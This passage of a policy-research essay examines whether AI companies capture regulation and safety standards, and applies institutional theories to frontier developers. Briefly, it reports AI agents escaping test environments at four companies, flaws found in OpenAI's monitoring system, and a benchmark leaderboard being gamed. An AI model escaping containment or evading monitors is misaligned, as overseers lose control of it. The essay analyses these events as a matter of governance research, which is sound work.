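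Reputation had become a pressing concern by September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents had escaped their test environments. Meta still rejected a slowdown, so embarrassment alone doesn't determine a company's position. A company that cares mostly about appearances should prefer promises that nobody can check, such as the Paris Call, to giving METR the right to publish what it finds inside the company.

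The most useful evidence would come from a change in market position. If Meta took the lead and began to ask for mandatory tests, or if Anthropic fell behind and stopped asking for them, position would look like a better explanation than belief. Anthropic's history so far doesn't settle the question. Amodei had mixed feelings about California's SB 1047 in 2024, and two years later he wanted the government to be able to block releases. In that time Anthropic became a market leader and its models became much more dangerous, so either change could explain his shift.

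## How much influence has been shown

A company's motive for requesting a rule doesn't show whether anyone acted on the request. A sincere company can talk legislators into a bad rule, and a selfish one can ask for something useful or get nowhere. People who say that the industry has captured AI regulation are usually making four claims at once:

1. Companies take part in making the rules.
2. They get what they ask for.
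3. They get it because they asked.
4. The public is worse off as a result.

Claims about industry influence can concern participation, success, causation or harm. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so a finding of capture requires evidence of all four. Under that definition, lobbying is not capture if it fails or if the change it wins improves the rule.

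Suppose a draft standard requires makers of hiring systems to test for bias every three months. A developer writes to the committee asking for yearly tests, and the final version requires yearly tests. The letter and the two versions prove that the developer took part and got what it asked for. It is harder to prove that the developer caused the change, because the committee may have planned it already, or forty small firms may have asked for the same thing. A researcher would need evidence of what the committee would otherwise have done, such as minutes that record its reasons. To show harm, the researcher would also have to show that yearly tests let more discrimination go unnoticed and that this outweighs the money saved.

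Showing harm also requires agreement on what regulation should achieve. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what the goals of regulating general-purpose AI should be, they got 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the experts also named innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. People who prioritize different goals may therefore disagree about whether a rule is too weak.

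### What experts, news stories and company documents show

The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024. The interviewees were mostly researchers and civil society staff, along with one current and one former congressional staffer. None worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

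| Channel | Example | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Publishing a safety policy that becomes the starting point for regulation | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings with policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Paying for university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of training data | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers deferring to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
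| Media capture | Sponsored articles | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money for sympathetic candidates | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |

These counts show how many experts thought a channel important, not how often it works. The list may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The interviews are good evidence of participation but offer only informed opinion about causation, and they predate the laws on safety frameworks in California, New York and Illinois.

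In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying to sponsoring conferences, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around four events: the British, South Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They counted 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none.

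The total depends heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The total also depends on who coded the articles. Two people coded each one, and at first they picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is normal, but another team might well have reached a different total.

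The list also counts things that other definitions of capture leave out. It includes lobbying, whether or not it works, and disregard for existing laws, such as those on copyright or privacy. Disregarding a law may be serious misconduct, but it isn't influence over the content of the rules. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not address how these mechanisms affect regulation. The team adds, in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, that it cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' disenfranchisement. The study is therefore evidence of participation, but it leaves open whether that participation changed regulation or caused harm. A count of news reports cannot justify the study's call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

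It can be hard to tell what a company wants, because companies can hedge by presenting different visions of governance to different audiences. *Strategising imaginaries* (Mao, Richter and Katzenbach, 2025) analysed documents from companies based in China, Germany and the United States, covering 2017 to 2023. It identified "Responsible AI" and "Trustworthy AI" as hedging "imaginaries", roughly the pictures of a desirable future that people attach to a technology. Both phrases are vague enough to use when welcoming new laws or when arguing for self-regulation. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

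Hedging makes success difficult to measure. If a company praises binding rules in parliament and voluntary ones to investors, it gets something it asked for in either case. A researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which request counts, and a request to delete a particular clause is a better choice than a slogan. The work on hedging is evidence that companies participate by trying to frame the debate, but it doesn't show that they influence the result. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), which looked for industry framings in six US Senate hearings with 21 witnesses, has the same limit, because a senator may repeat a company's phrase and still vote against the company.

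### Comments to regulators

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from US federal agencies. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The study had looked for signs that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material that nobody else can match, as some scholars suspect, and found nearly the reverse.

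This is evidence against one route to capture, but not against company influence in general, since an official may accept OpenAI's account of how its models work without needing a citation. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed anything, because many of the proposals had not led to regulation.

None of these studies measures how much companies affected a finished standard, because none compares the standard's text before and after the companies intervened. Wei and colleagues interviewed their experts more than two years before CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286. News coverage wouldn't provide this comparison, since reporters rarely follow a committee draft clause by clause.

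### Matching requests to changes

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), a study of US environmental rules, shows how public comments could be compared with final rules. Fan and Yao split proposed rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched comments to the obligations they addressed. They then checked what happened to each obligation in the final rule. Their sample had 70,075 comments and 12,243 obligations.

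Obligations changed 69% of the time when at least five commenters had addressed them, compared with 51.5% of the time otherwise. But within a single rule, the link between comments and changes was too weak to distinguish from chance, so the gap may only reflect which rules attract comments. Most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on.

Given the 51.5% figure, counting the clauses that changed after a company objected can overstate its influence. If about half of all clauses change anyway, a company that objects to ten at random will see about five change without having influenced anyone. To be evidence of influence, a change must also go in the direction the company wanted, and judging that takes human readers. Fan and Yao found that software that measures text similarity could not reliably separate editorial changes from substantive ones.

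In a hypothetical example, a draft AI standard has 200 requirements, and companies ask the committee to weaken 40 of them. Of those 40, 24 (60%) end up weaker, but so do 64 (40%) of the 160 requirements the companies left alone. The companies' apparent effect is therefore 20 percentage points, or 8 of the 40 requirements rather than 24.

Suppose that hospitals and small firms had also asked for 20 of the same 40 changes, and that the committee agreed to 18 of those. The large companies would then have got 6 of the 20 changes that only they requested, or 30%, which is below the rate for requirements they never mentioned. They would have got most of what they asked for, with no sign that asking made a difference. Even this comparison could mislead, because companies may focus their effort on the requirements the committee is least willing to change.

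Official replies to comments are a poor substitute for comparing texts. In US rulemaking generally, *DOCKET* (2026) found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered and disagreed with 35%. But Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect a rule in court.

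Matching comments to changes would also miss influence on the first draft. If a company's internal policy becomes the initial text of a standard, as can happen in JTC 21, the company has nothing to object to, so the study finds no influence. This is agenda-setting, the channel that Wei's interviewees named most often. A researcher would have to compare the first draft with earlier contributions to detect it.

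Changes of personnel offer another way to test causation. Logeart (2025) compared similar organisations that lobbied the EU and found that those with access to policymakers were more likely to succeed, especially if they had more meetings or met more senior officials. When a policymaker leaves, an organisation loses a contact but keeps its expertise. Logeart followed these departures and found that connections explained more of the advantage than information did. The study isn't about AI, but it bears on the best defence of company involvement, that companies' influence comes from their expertise. A similar study of a standards committee could test whether a text changes direction when its editor leaves a company.

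Researchers have separately completed several parts of such a study for AI. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) examined what companies and other groups wanted from the AI Act, but not what they got. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated one. The companies wrote these frameworks themselves, so the result is not evidence of influence over anyone else, but it shows that line-by-line coding works on AI texts.

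Corporate Europe Observatory has come closer to matching requests with outcomes by comparing Google's and Microsoft's lobbying papers with a later draft of the EU's code of practice. It also says it obtained a document in which Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of detailed amendments to the AI Act. Researchers could check each amendment against the final law. A few striking matches are no substitute for that full check, because a campaign group has little reason to publicise the requests that failed.

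Secrecy is the main obstacle to doing this for a standard. For EN 18286, a researcher would need the successive drafts, the comments, the committee's reply to each one, and the commenters' employers or clients. JTC 21 keeps its working documents closed and does not publish affiliations. Well-meaning public bodies can create the same difficulty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations led to SB 53, received more than 60 submissions on its draft, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Its working group explained how it had responded, but it had promised not to attribute feedback to individual submitters, so readers can't tell whose suggestions it took.

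### Defeats, awkward findings and quarrels

Companies have lost some important arguments. JTC 21 did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's standard on quality management, although large technology companies reportedly wanted it to. OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had signed the EU code as complying with SB 53, but the state did not. Meta refused to sign the EU code after calling its second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory quoted.

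Defeats like these show that large companies don't always get their way, but a company can lose one clause and win another that matters more to it, or win in part. Large technology companies pressed the EU to leave the most advanced models unregulated. The AI Act does regulate them, but Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) saw the result as a near-exemption and blamed lobbying. Whether the lobbying succeeded depends on whether one compares the result with what the companies wanted or with what the European Parliament had proposed.

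Evaluators have also published findings that embarrassed the companies giving them access, as METR and Redwood Research did with the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system. These reports are evidence that dependence on access doesn't always stop an evaluator from publishing criticism. They can't show how often it does, because outsiders never see what an evaluator softened or a developer redacted.

When companies disagree, the fact that one of them got what it wanted is even weaker evidence of influence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a federally supervised standards body, while Meta and Nvidia objected, so some large company was bound to get what it wanted. Rivalry can protect the public when companies disagree, but not when they want the same thing, as Google and Microsoft did over discrimination in the EU code.

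### How far the known cases go

| Case | Participation | Success | Causation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company seats on JTC 21 | Shown | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act | Shown | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Discrimination in the EU code | Shown | Shown | Some evidence | Not shown |
| New York's RAISE Act | Shown | Largely | Possible | Not shown |
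| Length of review in Executive Order 14409 | Shown | Partly | Disputed | Not shown |

The evidence for causation is strongest for the EU code, because the drafters needed the signatures of the companies that had asked for the change. A record of the drafters' reasons could settle the matter. To show that the change caused harm, a researcher would also have to find cases of discrimination that a compulsory assessment under the code would have prevented and that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems did not prevent.

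Most of the documents that could reveal companies' influence are closed, so the causation column would have much the same gaps whether companies had a great deal of influence or very little. Harm is harder to establish because most of the rules are new. The weakened RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, and even when it does, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened under the stricter bill.

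## Do theories of institutional strategy fit AI companies?

The concept of institutional strategy comes from a study of Canadian forensic accountants, who investigate fraud and estimate financial losses for use in court. The study, *Institutional Strategy* (Lawrence, 1999), describes two forms. A membership strategy defines who belongs to a community and what membership means. A standardisation strategy establishes technical, legal or market standards that define the "normal" way to produce a good or service. The accountants used both. Their membership rules and practice standards made a practitioner's personal reputation more important, which gave clients' claims more credibility and made it harder for newcomers to enter the business.

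Much of what AI companies do to influence standards and testing falls under one heading or both.

| Case | Membership | Standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on JTC 21 | | A company's internal policy can become a first draft |
| Safety frameworks | | A company practice became a legal duty |
| Model Context Protocol | Dues buy seats on the foundation's board | Rivals adopted Anthropic's format |
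| Developers' own benchmarks | | Other companies report scores on them |
| Private evaluators | Developers choose who gets in | Early contracts may become the usual terms |
| Planned standards authority | It would certify auditors | It would set the tests |

Some of the companies' behaviour fits neither. When Meta tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, it exploited the leaderboard's rules without changing them. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's October report, it limited what outsiders could learn, but it didn't change who could evaluate a model or what a normal evaluation involves. The same goes for a developer that withholds a model from a government institute.

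Control over access matters more in AI than in forensic accounting, because AI developers own the models that outsiders want to examine, whereas forensic accountants examine other people's books. Lawrence drew his two strategies from that one small profession, so there was little reason to expect them to cover everything. Controlling access should probably count as a third, because a company that sets the terms of access can affect a test's result without winning a committee vote.

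### Why organisations in a field grow alike

Several other theories make more definite predictions. The best known is from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* reports that Powell used to see colourfully dressed students change into sober clothes just before their job interviews.

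*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) gives three causes of isomorphism, the process by which organisations come to resemble one another. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from others an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another when they are unsure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training take the same ideas from job to job.

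DiMaggio and Powell didn't test the hypotheses in their paper *The Iron Cage Revisited*, as AcaWiki's summary points out, but some of them fit AI well. *The Iron Cage Revisited* predicts that organisations will become more alike the more they deal with the state, and that this will happen faster when they have few models to copy and the technology is uncertain. Frontier developers meet all three conditions, so their safety practices should have converged quickly.

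On paper, AI developers have become more alike. Twelve now publish safety frameworks with many elements in common, and the rules look similar too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine texts: six state bills, the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for a written safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication.

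But companies could also write similar frameworks because they face similar dangers. Two developers working independently might both decide to test whether their models can help someone make bioweapons. A shared arbitrary detail is better evidence of pressure or copying. OpenAI's governance framework uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, which OpenAI is unlikely to have arrived at on its own. In that case the pressure was coercive. Google DeepMind's footnote crediting METR, Anthropic and OpenAI is decent evidence of the other two kinds.

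The frameworks still differ in substance. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if other developers do, and Anthropic has dropped its threshold for nuclear weapons. Isomorphism also can't explain why Google asked for an industry-funded regulator while Meta, another rich American company facing much the same government, opposed one.

Similar documents don't prove that companies behave similarly, either. Institutional theorists call it "decoupling" when an organisation adopts the structure people expect but carries on working as before. Raynard, Johnson and Greenwood's *Institutional Theory and Strategic Management* gives the example of accountants who present their work as a rigorous science when much of it is subjective. Outsiders would struggle to detect decoupling at an AI company. So the theory explains well why frontier developers have safety frameworks, but it is little help in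 judging how strict those frameworks are or whether the companies follow them.

### Oliver's five responses

In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver objected that theories of conformity left out organisations' own interests. She set out five ways organisations can respond to pressure, ranging from complying with it to trying to control its source. Like DiMaggio and Powell, she drew on earlier research and presented no new data.

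| Response | What the organisation does | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Conforms | OpenAI and Anthropic obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates |
| Compromise | Bargains, or balances conflicting demands | OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 as officials asked, while Altman criticised the arrangement |
| Avoidance | Disguises non-conformity or escapes the rule | Possibly, companies that keep some promises outside the document California can enforce |
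| Defiance | Openly refuses | Meta would not sign the EU code |
| Manipulation | Tries to co-opt, replace or control the source of the pressure | Three developers plan their own standards authority |

"Manipulation" is Oliver's technical term and doesn't imply deceit. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) summarises her predictions. Organisations are more likely to comply when they benefit from it, and more likely to resist when the people they depend on want incompatible things or when a demand conflicts with their own goals.

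Winecoff and Watkins applied the theory to AI by interviewing 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American start-ups. More than half of them regarded "AI" as a vague term that mainly served to impress investors and clients. They used it in their marketing anyway, but tried to keep to their scientific standards in their work. They were complying outwardly while resisting in practice, much as Oliver would expect of small firms that need money. The entrepreneurs welcomed privacy law but had mixed views of the US drug regulator's process for approving medical AI. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, and most of the pressure came from investors rather than safety regulators, so the findings are only a rough guide to a company like OpenAI.

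A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense is a harder test of these theories. In February 2026 the department demanded to be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans (Abiri, 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never publicly given an American company, and Anthropic sued.

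Oliver's theory can explain the refusal, because the demand conflicted with the company's stated goals. But it could have explained compliance just as easily, because giving in would have kept a powerful customer happy. The theory lists the considerations without weighting them. It also assumes that companies respond to existing pressure, whereas Anthropic published its first safety framework before any law required one. The typology is useful for describing what AI companies do, but it is of little help in predicting it.

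### Whether change starts at the centre or the edge

An institutional entrepreneur is a person or organisation that uses its resources to create or change an institution. This idea raises the "paradox of embedded agency". Sminia's *Strategizing with Institutional Theory* explains that institutions impose order on what people do, so it isn't obvious how anyone inside them could choose a different course.

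One solution is to look for change among organisations at the edge of a field, which have less to lose from it. In *A Theory of Fields* (2012), the sociologists Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam distinguish incumbents, who dominate a field and benefit from its rules, from challengers, who put up with the rules while they wait for a chance to change them. Their main cases are the American struggle over racial equality and the US mortgage market. Incumbents normally defend the existing order, and a crisis that starts outside the field often gives challengers that chance.

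The large accounting firms seem to be a counterexample. In *Institutional Entrepreneurship in Mature Fields*, Greenwood and Suddaby (2006) studied how the five biggest firms began to offer accounting, consulting and legal services in a single firm, even though the existing order served them well. They had grown too large and too international for their national professional bodies to control. They also worked daily with multinational clients and other professions, so they could see other ways to run a business.

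An earlier study, by Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002), in *Theorizing Change*, followed accounting firms in the Canadian province of Alberta from 1977 to 1997 and sets out change in six stages:

1. A jolt, such as a new technology or law, unsettles the field.
2. New players appear, or existing ones gain influence.
3. Organisations try out their own solutions.
4. Someone "theorises" the change by naming a general failing and justifying a remedy.
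5. The remedy spreads.
6. People take it for granted.

In Alberta, the professional associations mattered most at the fourth stage. They hosted the debate, declared the new services appropriate for accountants and urged members to adopt them.

Safety frameworks went through the first five stages in about three years. ChatGPT was the jolt. METR identified the problem, that companies had no agreed point at which danger would make them stop, and proposed a solution. Summits and laws then spread it. Safety frameworks are still some way from the sixth stage, when people take a practice for granted. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than three years after making it, which suggests that the practice was not yet taken for granted. AI also lacks a professional body with the authority of Alberta's accounting institutes, so METR, the Frontier Model Forum and several governments shared the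 work of endorsing frameworks.

The evidence from AI is mixed on who starts institutional change. METR was a small outsider in 2023, and the first company to adopt its idea was much smaller than Google, so challengers started that change, as Fligstein and McAdam would expect. But by 2026 the three leading developers were putting forward the plan for a standards authority, which fits Greenwood and Suddaby's theory better.

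Whether a company is an incumbent or a challenger also depends on the field. OpenAI is an incumbent among frontier developers but a newcomer at ISO, while Meta is an incumbent in social media but a challenger in frontier AI. A researcher who chooses the field after seeing the result could make it fit either theory.

Greenwood and Suddaby's explanation of where new ideas come from fits the AI companies better than their claim about the centre does. The companies took nearly all their proposals from other fields. Anthropic's safety levels came from biology laboratories, Hassabis's standards body from stockbroking, Altman's forum from nuclear inspection and Amodei's tests from aviation. This helps explain the paradox, since people can be thoroughly shaped by one field and still copy something from another. But the same borrowing also counts as mimetic isomorphism, so it doesn't help distinguish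 the theories.

### When company practice defines compliance

Laws often state a duty in general terms and leave organisations to work out how to meet it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that the methods they choose then affect what the law means, a process scholars call legal endogeneity.

*The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999) traces this through grievance procedures, the systems employers set up to hear discrimination complaints. Professionals promoted these procedures as a way to comply with civil rights law, and employers adopted them to save money and to show that they were complying. Courts gradually came to include the procedures in their idea of fair treatment, which gave legal value to what had begun as a gesture.

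*When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions in job discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges deferred more to employers' procedures, and some inferred from the mere existence of a procedure that the employer had not discriminated. Judges deferred most when the plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on something about the employer that a judge could not observe.

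Applied to AI, this theory predicts that regulators and courts will come to accept a safety framework as evidence of safety, whether or not the framework works. Conditions favour this outcome because SB 53 refers to "industry-consensus best practices" and it is very hard for a judge to observe what a model might do.

The legislative record fits the theory fairly well. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to include a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they later removed it. New York's bill lost a similar duty. Illinois, however, made outside audits compulsory, which shows that legislatures can require more than companies already do.

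The sequence in AI was also the reverse of Edelman's. In her cases, the law came first, employers responded, and judges later accepted the response. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before there was a law, and legislators wrote the practice into the statute. Company practice therefore affected the law more directly than in Edelman's cases, but also more visibly, because elected politicians debated the text and voted on it.

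The claim about deference is still mostly a prediction, since SB 53 has applied only since January 2026. The closest example so far is in Europe. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code of practice, and that signatories can count on "increased trust". The Commission announced this openly, whereas American judges came to defer gradually, over decades. But a company that follows a weak clause of the code may still satisfy the Commission more easily than one that handles the same risk better in its own way.

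Deference is not always harmful, because a procedure that starts as a gesture can come to have real effects. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies, and treated them as institutional entrepreneurs inside their firms. These workers had little authority over products. They made the most progress when they could present a concern as a matter of legal compliance or product quality, so even a vague law helped them. They tended to make no progress on other concerns.

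### Existing studies and the word "constitution"

Little research applies these theories to AI, and little of it is about the companies that build the most capable models. *New institutional theory and AI*, a review of business and management research, found that a comprehensive theory of AI was largely absent. Endacott and Leonardi write about organisations that use AI, which they argue will become more alike because their software will repeat patterns from the same pooled data.

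*A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change* (Larsen, 2021) offers a way to classify fields and illustrates it with facial recognition in the United States. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) proposes examining choices about how AI should behave using the idea that different institutions teach people different notions of what is reasonable.

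Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) collected questionnaires from 12 decision makers in universities, government, business and civil society for *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*. They call their report preliminary, and 12 people can't represent a field. Still, it includes a useful warning against guessing motives from job titles. An executive at a large technology company described making some decisions for the good of society, while an academic weighed projects by their cost-effectiveness.

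The liveliest argument is over Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" for a long document, published in January 2026, on how Claude should think and behave. Anthropic uses the document in training. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue that the name gives it the legitimacy of public law without the accountability. In a constitutional state, different people write, enforce and interpret the laws, whereas Anthropic does all three for Claude and can rewrite the text when it likes.

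Abiri makes a similar case but gives the company more credit. He calls the constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind and doesn't doubt its authors' sincerity. He objects that publishing a decision doesn't give the people it affects any say in it. In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped with the company's by roughly half. A model trained on their list showed less bias across nine social categories and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. The 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment.

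*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that citizens draft a constitution that every frontier model in their country would have to follow. That would deal with the problem of legitimacy, but a majority can still write bad principles, and a company with customers in dozens of countries might have to train its models on dozens of constitutions.

Theories of institutional strategy help explain why the word "constitution" might matter. The grievance procedures in the 1999 study resembled public courts, and this helped real courts accept them. A company document that looks like a constitution could benefit in the same way. But neither Klaassen and Schroeder nor Abiri measured whether the name makes anyone trust Claude more. A fairly cheap experiment could test this by showing people the same text under two titles, "constitution" and "training guidelines". The word can also be read innocently,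 since clubs and charities have constitutions, as Klaassen and Schroeder accept, and "constitution" can simply mean a person's make-up.

Both articles point out that Claude models for the US military may not follow the same constitution. Anthropic says in the constitution that it covers general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so this is not a clear case of decoupling. In the dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic relied on its contract.

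### Features of AI that might break the theories

The AI industry's youth alone doesn't rule out applying these theories. DiMaggio and Powell wrote about what happens as a field takes shape. Larsen adds that a field with few settled rules can move fast but is more likely to be contested, which describes the past three years of AI well. Greenwood and Suddaby's theory is harder to apply because they studied a mature profession, and an industry with no settled centre offers little evidence about whether change starts at the centre.

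The speed of change is a bigger problem, because a practice has to last for a while before people take it for granted. Some older institutions have lasted even though their details change often. The World Anti-Doping Agency revises its list of banned substances every year, and athletes still accept that there will be a list and a test. AI companies may likewise come to take having a safety framework for granted, even as its thresholds keep changing. Researchers should therefore look for institutions in the general form of a rule, and expect the details to be out of date by the time they publish.

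Companies in other industries have also controlled how their products are measured. Drug companies run their own trials, but they can't sell a drug until a regulator has reviewed the data. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Regulators could buy the car and drive it on a road, but an outsider can't buy an unreleased AI model. That lack of access strengthens Edelman's prediction, since judges deferred most on matters they couldn't observe.

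Industry leaders rarely say that their own product is dangerous. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development of frontier AI, within days of one another according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The chemical company DuPont is a partial precedent. It was the largest maker of CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, and in 1986 it announced its support for international limits on them. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes, whereas AI developers have no substitute for the product they are warning about and are still racing to improve it.

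These warnings fit Oliver's typology least well. When Amodei asks for the government to have the power to block releases, he may be accepting a pressure he expects anyway, which is acquiescence, or trying to control the form it takes, which is manipulation. The request looks the same in both cases. The warnings fit DiMaggio and Powell's theory better, because a company can gain approval by admitting a danger and appearing to be the most careful about it.

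Governments have often asked an industry to agree on rules first. The EU does this for product safety, and many countries long let accountants regulate themselves. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for a similar arrangement, with industry-led safety standards alongside government oversight (Borak 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*).

The older studies are most useful here because this feature is so familiar, and accounting is a warning of how such arrangements can end. Canning and O'Dwyer, in *Regulation and Governance of the Professions*, describe the end of the profession's delegated self-regulation. *Transnational regulation of professional services* found instead that, while the largest firms were growing, regulation moved from trying to keep professional work apart from commercial interests toward embracing those interests.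 A government that leaves AI standards to the developers could see either result, or the second followed by the first.

### Results that would count against the theories

Institutional theory has a reputation for being able to explain opposite outcomes. A theorist can call it isomorphism if Meta signs an agreement and defiance if Meta refuses. Sminia cites critics who regard institutional theory as less a theory than a brand that researchers identify with. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* points out part of the trouble, which is that the word "institution" covers different phenomena that need different theories. Schneiberg and Clemens add that political and economic explanations can be impossible to tell apart from sociological ones in practice. A company that copies a rival to win approval behaves much like one that copies to make money.

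The objection is fair given how people often use these theories, but each theory makes at least one claim that could turn out to be wrong.

| Theory | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Lawrence: membership and standardisation | Control over access explains more of companies' influence than the two strategies together |
| DiMaggio and Powell: isomorphism | Developers deal more with governments, the technology stays uncertain, and their practices grow less alike |
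| Oliver: five responses | Companies that face conflicting demands resist no more often than companies that don't |
| Greenwood and Suddaby: change from the centre | Leading companies rarely start the practices that later spread, even after outgrowing their regulators |
| Fligstein and McAdam: incumbents and challengers | Incumbents regularly overturn rules that favour them when there has been no crisis |
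| Edelman: legal endogeneity | Regulators and courts often penalise companies that followed common industry practice |

To make these tests fair, a researcher would have to write down which companies count as leaders in 2027, and in which field, before finding out who started the changes of 2028.

Researchers also need to separate the causes of similarity between companies. Suppose two developers' frameworks share 24 of 40 possible commitments today and 30 in two years, but a new law forced both to adopt eight of the 30, none of which they shared before. They would then share only 22 by choice, two fewer than at the start. This would support the coercive part of DiMaggio and Powell's theory, because the law made the companies more alike, and count against the mimetic part, because their voluntary practices became less alike.

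Illinois may provide a direct test of Edelman's theory after compulsory audits begin there in 2028. An auditor could eventually report that a developer fully followed its safety framework but that its model was still dangerous. If Edelman is right, officials will be inclined to treat the company as having complied.
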